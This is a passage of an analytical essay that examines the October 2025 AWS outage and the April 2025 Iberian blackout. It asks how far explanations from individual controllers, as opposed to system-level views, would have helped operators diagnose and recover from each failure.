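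Emptying the queue breaks the cycle. That leaves only 5,000 machines waiting, and they all have leases about 15 minutes later. With these figures, the manager recovers without help if fewer than 8,000 machines need leases at the start, and gets stuck if more do.

A metastable failure is one that continues after its trigger is gone. One researcher in the field told the University of New Hampshire that AWS appeared to have a team dedicated to such failures. Even so, AWS had no established recovery procedure for this case, and its engineers tried several remedies before finding one that worked.

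Customers who tried to start a server during this period received the message "insufficient capacity". The message was an accurate explanation of EC2's decision, because no machine with a valid lease was free, but it was misleading because the machines were working properly. An engineer who had only this explanation might have looked for more machines.

The lease manager could have reported, "The attempt to lease machine 4,012 timed out, so a new attempt has joined the queue." From one such message, an operator might suspect a slow machine. A summary of thousands of them, with the length of the queue and the number of leases granted, would show that the manager was working constantly without finishing anything. Operators could probably have chosen a remedy from that summary, without an explanation from any other program. The cycle ran mainly between the manager and its own queue, so an explanation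 of that one controller could cover nearly all of it. A common timeline would also have shown that the trouble began with DynamoDB, but that mattered less by then because DynamoDB was working again.

### Health checks that removed working equipment

The manager had leases on all its machines by 5:28 AM, and the backlog moved to the Network Manager, a program that sends each new server the settings it needs to communicate. By 6:21 AM the settings were arriving late, so EC2 could start new servers, but they could not communicate properly.

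A separate system checks the health of AWS's network load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes equipment out of service if it fails a check. This system was bringing new servers into service before their settings had arrived, so sound equipment would fail a check, drop out of the directory, pass the next check and come back. The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity out of service by whole zones, the separate parts of the region that each have their own data centres.

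Starting at 7:04 AM, failed checks caused automation to shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. These servers were hard to replace because EC2 was still having trouble launching new ones.

The health-check system could have explained each removal by saying that the server had failed its check. On its own, this explanation would probably have misled engineers into inspecting a server that had nothing wrong with it. The Network Manager could have explained that a server's settings were still waiting in a queue, which would have revealed a backlog but not why customers were losing connections. Putting both sets of explanations on one timeline would have revealed the cause, because the same servers would have appeared in both, and each would have started passing its checks once its settings arrived.

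The failover program's reason, that health checks for a zone were failing or late, would have shown operators which program was removing the most capacity, and so which one to stop. It would not have led them to the backlog.

People who look after a single component have the same limited view. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* gives the example of an overloaded database. The team that owns it can report that the query pattern has changed, but has to ask another team why.

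AWS's monitoring detected the health-check trouble at 6:52 AM. According to its public status updates, as paraphrased in Vonng's *How One AWS DNS Failure Cascaded Across Half the Internet*, AWS reported network problems across several services at 7:14 AM. It had traced them to EC2's internal network by 8:04 AM and to the system that monitors load balancers by 8:43 AM. Locating the trouble took up to an hour and 51 minutes, though the engineers may have known more than they published. The later summary shows that the monitoring system was removing equipment that failed its checks, as it was meant to, and that the checks failed because of a backlog elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported on the day of the outage that the monitoring system had an issue, which was a natural reading of the updates.

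A single explanation might well have solved another problem that night. Customers could not open support cases, although the Support Center had moved to another region as planned. It was designed to ignore the program that supplied account data if that program failed to respond. Instead, the program returned invalid data, and the Support Center blocked legitimate users. An explanation that named the account data as the reason for blocking a user would have led an engineer directly to the bad input, as the attributions did for the stuck outdoor thermometer.

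### Recovery with and without a full diagnosis

The engineers ended all three failures by repairing, throttling, restarting or switching off something. Most of these steps required much less than a complete diagnosis. The last column of the table is an inference.

| Step | Time | What the engineers had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Restore DynamoDB's addresses by hand | By 2:25 AM | The directory entry was empty and the Enactors could not refill it |
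| Throttle new work and restart lease managers | From 4:14 AM | The queue was not clearing |
| Switch off DNS automation in every region | By 5:38 AM | A similar failure could happen elsewhere |
| Disable automatic failover | 9:36 AM | Failover was removing working equipment |
| Switch DNS automation back on everywhere | By 28 October | The exact sequence of events, and that the fix worked |

By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the failure, engineers had identified DynamoDB's directory entry as the source of the outage. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, puts this 12 minutes earlier in its *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Yan Cui, a software specialist quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, objects that the directory failure was only the first symptom and that the root cause was the fault in the automation. He is right about the cause, but the engineers could restore the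 addresses without knowing how they had disappeared.

Engineers spent part of the 50 minutes sorting through alarms. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team responsible received hundreds and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. A better explanation of any single component would have competed with these alarms for the engineers' attention. Once they knew what to repair, they found that many of their tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken, so they fixed some of the tools first.

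A perfect explanation at 11:48 PM could thus have saved most of an hour of searching in an outage of more than 14 hours. Leases were running out during that search, so restoring DynamoDB an hour earlier would have left fewer machines needing new ones. The manager might then have caught up without help, as it does in the calculation when fewer than 8,000 machines are waiting, and the network backlog and health-check failures might not have happened. AWS has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

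Restarting the lease managers required the least understanding of the failure, because it emptied their queues and would have helped no matter what had filled them. Throttling new work also helps with many kinds of overload. Both remedies have drawbacks, though. Customers whose requests AWS had throttled, for example, still could not launch servers.

Disabling failover required a more specific judgement, because the engineers had to believe that the equipment it was removing was working properly. The change also worked as a test, like freezing one of the two room controllers. The connection errors cleared, which confirmed that the removals had been causing them. While failover was off, equipment with a real fault could stay in service. AWS switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, soon after EC2 recovered.

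Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) supports giving operators such switches, but notes that they are useful only to people with the expertise to know when to use them. Studying per-controller explanations beforehand could help operators build that expertise. The post also notes that AWS's planned fix, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover, adds more automation and could cause new failures.

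Engineers finished switching off the DNS automation worldwide almost six hours after the failure. By then they knew that a timing clash between programs had caused the failure, but not exactly which clash. They could stop the automation safely because it was designed so that the directory stays as it is if no new plan arrives. Howard said that DynamoDB could also manage for a while without adding capacity, which is planned weeks or months ahead. An operator whose plant needs constant adjustment could not safely stop its automation this way.

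Only the decision to turn the automation back on depended on the full diagnosis, which was slow. The team had to match the timing of events across megabytes of logs from three systems. Engineers had added to these logs over the years for other purposes, so the logs did not show the sequence clearly. The team searched them with Amazon Q, an AI assistant, which flagged an anomaly from about a minute after the failure began. The anomaly was an effect of the failure rather than its cause, but it narrowed the search to the right part of the logs, and the engineers worked out the sequence from there.

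Amazon Q did better when it compared the code with the formal model. Some of the differences it found were harmless simplifications in the model, and others were the changes that had led to the failure. The team had a validated fix by 22 October, two days after the outage, and installed it in the first region on 24 October.

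## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The programs in the AWS outage belonged to one company, which could read all their rules and logs. The controllers on the power grid of Spain and Portugal belong to many owners, from large utilities to households with solar panels. That grid collapsed at 12:33 PM on 28 April 2025 (all times in this section are Central European Summer Time). More than 50 million people lost power, and full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

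ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel's 472-page final report came out in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which is the panel's summary of the full report, finds that a combination of factors caused the blackout, with no single root cause. The blackout was the first in Europe to result from voltages that were too high.

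### Voltage, reactive power and oscillations

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and equipment disconnects automatically if the voltage rises too far above that. The voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

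As Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), a transmission line can either add reactive power to the grid or take it away. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. For example, suppose a busy line produces 60 units and absorbs 100. It takes a net 40 units from the grid, which holds the voltage down. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each line carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much, or 25 units, but still produces 60. Together the two lines add 70 units to the grid, which raises the voltage.

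An oscillation is a repeated swing in power, voltage and frequency. In the most familiar kind, generator rotors in one region speed up while those in another slow down, then the reverse. Inverter control software can also cause oscillations, through a different mechanism.

### The cure for the oscillations raised the voltage

By noon on 28 April, wind and sunlight were supplying about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it from the south-west. Few of the conventional power stations that steady the voltage by adjusting their reactive power were running there. Voltages had been fluctuating since the morning, and soon after 10:30 part of the 400 kV grid came close to 435 kV, the upper limit in Spain.

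At 12:03 a 0.63 Hz oscillation began, mainly affecting Spain and Portugal, and lasted about five minutes. The panel traced it to inverter controls in southern Spain. At 12:19 a slower oscillation of 0.21 Hz began and lasted about three minutes. During it, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe.

The Spanish and French grid operators responded with an agreed procedure. They reconnected transmission lines, which strengthened the ties between generators, and reduced the flow of power from Spain to France. They also set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power, which Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says has been highly effective for many years.

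Reconnecting lines and cutting exports also left less current in each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E confirms that the measures damped the oscillations, "naturally leading to voltage increase". The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

Reconnecting lines therefore damped the oscillations but made the voltage problem worse. Operators asked why they had reconnected a line could have correctly answered that it damped the oscillations, without mentioning voltage.

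How much harm the action did is less certain. At 12:32, ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, the voltage was below 420 kV and within limits. Bialek thinks the interaction between the oscillations and the voltage directly caused the blackout, but an engineer quoted by Science Media Centre España says the oscillations' exact role is unclear.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) also doubts that the remedy worked well. EPRI, a US research institute, estimated that the grid had almost no damping during the oscillations. It suggests that starting generators with suitable stabilisers generally works better than reconnecting lines, and asks why nobody used hydroelectric plants this way. These generators can also absorb reactive power, so they might have helped with both problems. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with an interest in how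 people explain the blackout, paid for the review.

### The collapse

The next 84 seconds went as follows. The sizes are in megawatts (MW), and Spain was using about 25,600 MW.

| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnected or cut output, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
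| | Net demand on local networks rose | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
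| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, and the whole system was down | |

When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. The panel's co-leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

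Two more remedies had side effects during the collapse. The link to France kept exporting power while Spain was running short, because operators had set it to constant power to damp the oscillations. Falling frequency also triggered automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation is too low. Those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even if operators had blocked the load shedding.

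### Devices that broke their rules and devices that followed them

Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spanish rules required them to meet a reference value at least 75% of the time, and ENTSO-E reports that some did not, though a few may have had exemptions. The rules did not specify how quickly a station had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that several stations seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings.

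Many protection devices also did not comply with the rules. These devices disconnect a plant before high voltage damages it, but the panel found that some were set to act below the voltage the plant had to withstand. Some also acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel judged that these plants disconnected too early. Nobody knows how many of the day's disconnections were premature, because the panel could not establish what caused most of the disconnections in the last second before collapse became unavoidable.

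Most renewable plants, in contrast, did what the regulations required. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power they absorbed, *Q*, was always the same fraction, *k*, of the power they generated, *P*:

*Q* = *k* *P*

If *k* were 0.2, the 500 MW cut in output after 12:32:00 would have removed 100 units of absorption (the unit is the megavar). The voltage does not appear in this rule, so the plants did not absorb more when the voltage rose. A plant in voltage-control mode follows a rule more like

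*Q* = *g* × (voltage − target),

where *g* sets the strength of the response. Such a plant absorbs more as the voltage climbs. In Portugal, where renewable plants above 1 MW helped control voltage, no generation disconnected until the trouble spread from Spain.

Load shedding and the link to France also worked as designed. About 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the rest stayed disconnected because operators had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have time. In France, about half of such reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

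Two of the rules were dangerous together. The Spanish 400 kV grid was allowed to run at up to 435 kV, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Plants whose protection was set correctly could therefore disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted range. Near Badajoz, one line disconnected when the measured voltage was 435.4 kV, although Modern Power Systems notes that the reading may already have included the effect of the disconnection.

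### What explanations could have told the control room

Operators had 29 minutes between the start of the first oscillation and 12:32, which was long enough to read some explanations. The most useful would probably have come from the conventional stations, such as "Absorbing 60 megavars, although the reference value is 100." Adding up such reports from the ten stations then supporting the voltage would have shown operators how far the stations' total absorption fell short of the plan.

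A renewable plant's explanation might have been that it was absorbing 20 megavars because its output was 100 MW. The operators would have learned nothing new from this, since the rule was in the regulations. They would still have had to work out what would happen to the voltage if hundreds of megawatts of such plants reduced output at the same time.

Explaining the inverter controls behind the first oscillation could have helped someone repair them, but operators would first have had to find which controls were responsible. During an oscillation, many plants respond to the same swings, and "it was following the voltage" could have been an accurate explanation of each plant's behavior. Grid engineers need simultaneous measurements from many points or impedance-based analysis to locate the source.

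After 12:32, operators had hardly any time to respond. The transformer near Granada might have reported that it disconnected because the voltage on its 220 kV side was too high. This would have been a useful clue, because the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV and an operator watching that side would have seen nothing alarming. But the next large disconnection came 19 seconds later, and two seconds after that the collapse could no longer be stopped. An operator who had diagnosed the problem at once would still have had to choose a reactor and connect it by hand.

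If every plant had sent the control room an explanation, operators would have had a long list of messages about high voltage by 12:33:18. The messages would have pointed to the right kind of problem, unlike the falling frequency, which triggered load shedding. But operators could not have learned from the messages how to stop the cascade or which plant would disconnect next.

Several kinds of system-level information would have been more useful before 12:32, including the reactive power margin, which is how much more reactive power the grid could absorb and how quickly. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin could have prevented the cascade. A live display of the margin might have led the operators to start another power station or reconnect reactors earlier, though the display alone would not have enlarged the margin.

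Another is the size of the side effects. Operators who know how many kilovolts each reconnected line adds can compare the total with the margin. The operator of the two heated rooms needs the cross-gain for the same reason. EPRI found that the voltage that morning was unusually sensitive to operators' actions, exports and changes in generation, so a figure calculated on a calmer day could have misled them.

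Operators also could not see most small generators. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose. From the control room, a disconnected rooftop system looks like extra demand because the household starts drawing its power from the grid. The panel still does not know how much of the 317 MW rise in net demand came from lost solar power and how much from appliances that use more power at higher voltages.

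Existing computer tools might not have filled these gaps. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and notes that the programs that check whether a grid can survive its next fault often run only every five or ten minutes. Operators who switch quickly can change the grid again before the next check runs. The published investigations do not document which tools the Spanish control room had, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the operators saw.

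Even a measure of the whole system can fail to show danger. Under the European scale for classifying grid incidents, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. On 28 April the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, and the earlier oscillations broke none of the scale's limits. These details come from a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report (*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026)). The scale is for reporting incidents afterwards, but an alarm with the same threshold would have sounded too late.

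### Eleven months of investigation

ENTSO-E set up the panel on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel met 16 times, published the facts in October 2025 and took until March 2026 to publish its analysis of the causes. By comparison, the AWS team had its fix within two days.

Much of the panel's difficulty was in getting data. Grid operators in Portugal and France supplied theirs promptly, but several Spanish generating companies and local network operators did not. Some plant owners told the panel they had no fault records, which would have shown when a device disconnected a plant and what voltage it had measured. ECO News reports that these gaps prevented the panel from learning why some plants had disconnected.

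The missing fault records complicate the sceptical claim, because such records are a basic form of per-controller explanation. Without them, the panel could reconstruct how rising voltage and disconnections reinforced each other, but could not determine which disconnections were premature. It needed both system-level and per-controller information for a full diagnosis, as the guarded claim predicts.

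The panel made 22 recommendations, many of which concern single devices. For example, it recommended that renewable plants control voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, that shunt reactors connect automatically, and that small solar systems stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. These measures change how a device behaves at its terminals, whether or not anyone understands the device better.

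The panel also recommends that grid operators have a live view of reactive power margins and more high-resolution monitors that can locate oscillations. They should share models of how their grids respond to disturbances, and study small generators that nobody can currently observe. Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other countries do, which would restore a gap between normal operating voltages and those that trigger disconnection. To speed up future investigations, the panel wants a permanent data-sharing agreement, so that lawyers do not have to negotiate access after each incident.

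Power Magazine lists no recommendation to explain why a controller acted as it did. The closest one is that grid operators should check every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, to find wrong settings before they contribute to a blackout. Operators would have had many cases to check, since EPRI reports that high voltage had frequently disconnected Spanish plants before April 2025. If a plant's record showed that it had disconnected at a voltage it should have withstood, an engineer could have corrected the setting months earlier. Explanations could therefore have been much more useful in the months before the blackout than in the last 78 seconds before it.

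### The dispute over responsibility

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, and the organisations involved disagree about who is liable. Red Eléctrica blames the power companies. It concluded in its June 2025 report that some plants had disconnected wrongly and others had broken the voltage-control rules. It also simulated the collapse and found that Spain's grid would have stayed synchronised with France's if the conventional stations had followed those rules.

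According to Orain (2025), the Spanish government's report criticised the power stations but also held Red Eléctrica responsible. The number of stations scheduled to control the voltage that day was the lowest of the year. One in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided on the morning of the blackout that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Endesa, which owns power stations, says the core problem was the rule that kept renewable plants at a fixed power factor.

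These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The blackout might have been avoided if the conventional stations had complied, if more of them had been running, or if renewable plants had controlled the voltage. Each organisation emphasises a change that someone else should have made. A test that accepts only one answer, like Who&When, would count one of these as correct and the others as wrong. Red Eléctrica's simulation comes from an interested party, and it does not show that compliance was the only change that would have prevented the blackout.

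Recordings of telephone calls have added to the dispute. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that technicians had noticed irregularities by January 2025. Red Eléctrica says that people are misreading the recordings and maintains in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) that the official reports show it did not fail. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law and against the large generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. The results were not known when Bialek wrote in August.

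### If the controllers had been learned

The devices in these accounts were conventional, like the programs at AWS. Engineers had written their rules or chosen their settings, and the most important rule, the fixed power factor, was in a public regulation. The blackout is therefore no better evidence than the AWS outage of how hard it is to diagnose learned controllers.

A learned controller that absorbed reactive power in proportion to its plant's output would have had the same effect on the voltage as the existing rules, and operators would have had the same 78 seconds. Bialek similarly says that engineers understand each of today's inverters well, but not what happens when thousands of them share a grid.

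Explanations would matter more if a learned controller decided when to disconnect the plant. A conventional protection setting is a number in a file, which an engineer can compare with the grid rules in minutes. A learned controller may contain no such number, so the engineer would have to find out at what voltage, and under what conditions, it disconnects the plant. An explanation could suggest where to look, but the engineer would still have to test the controller.
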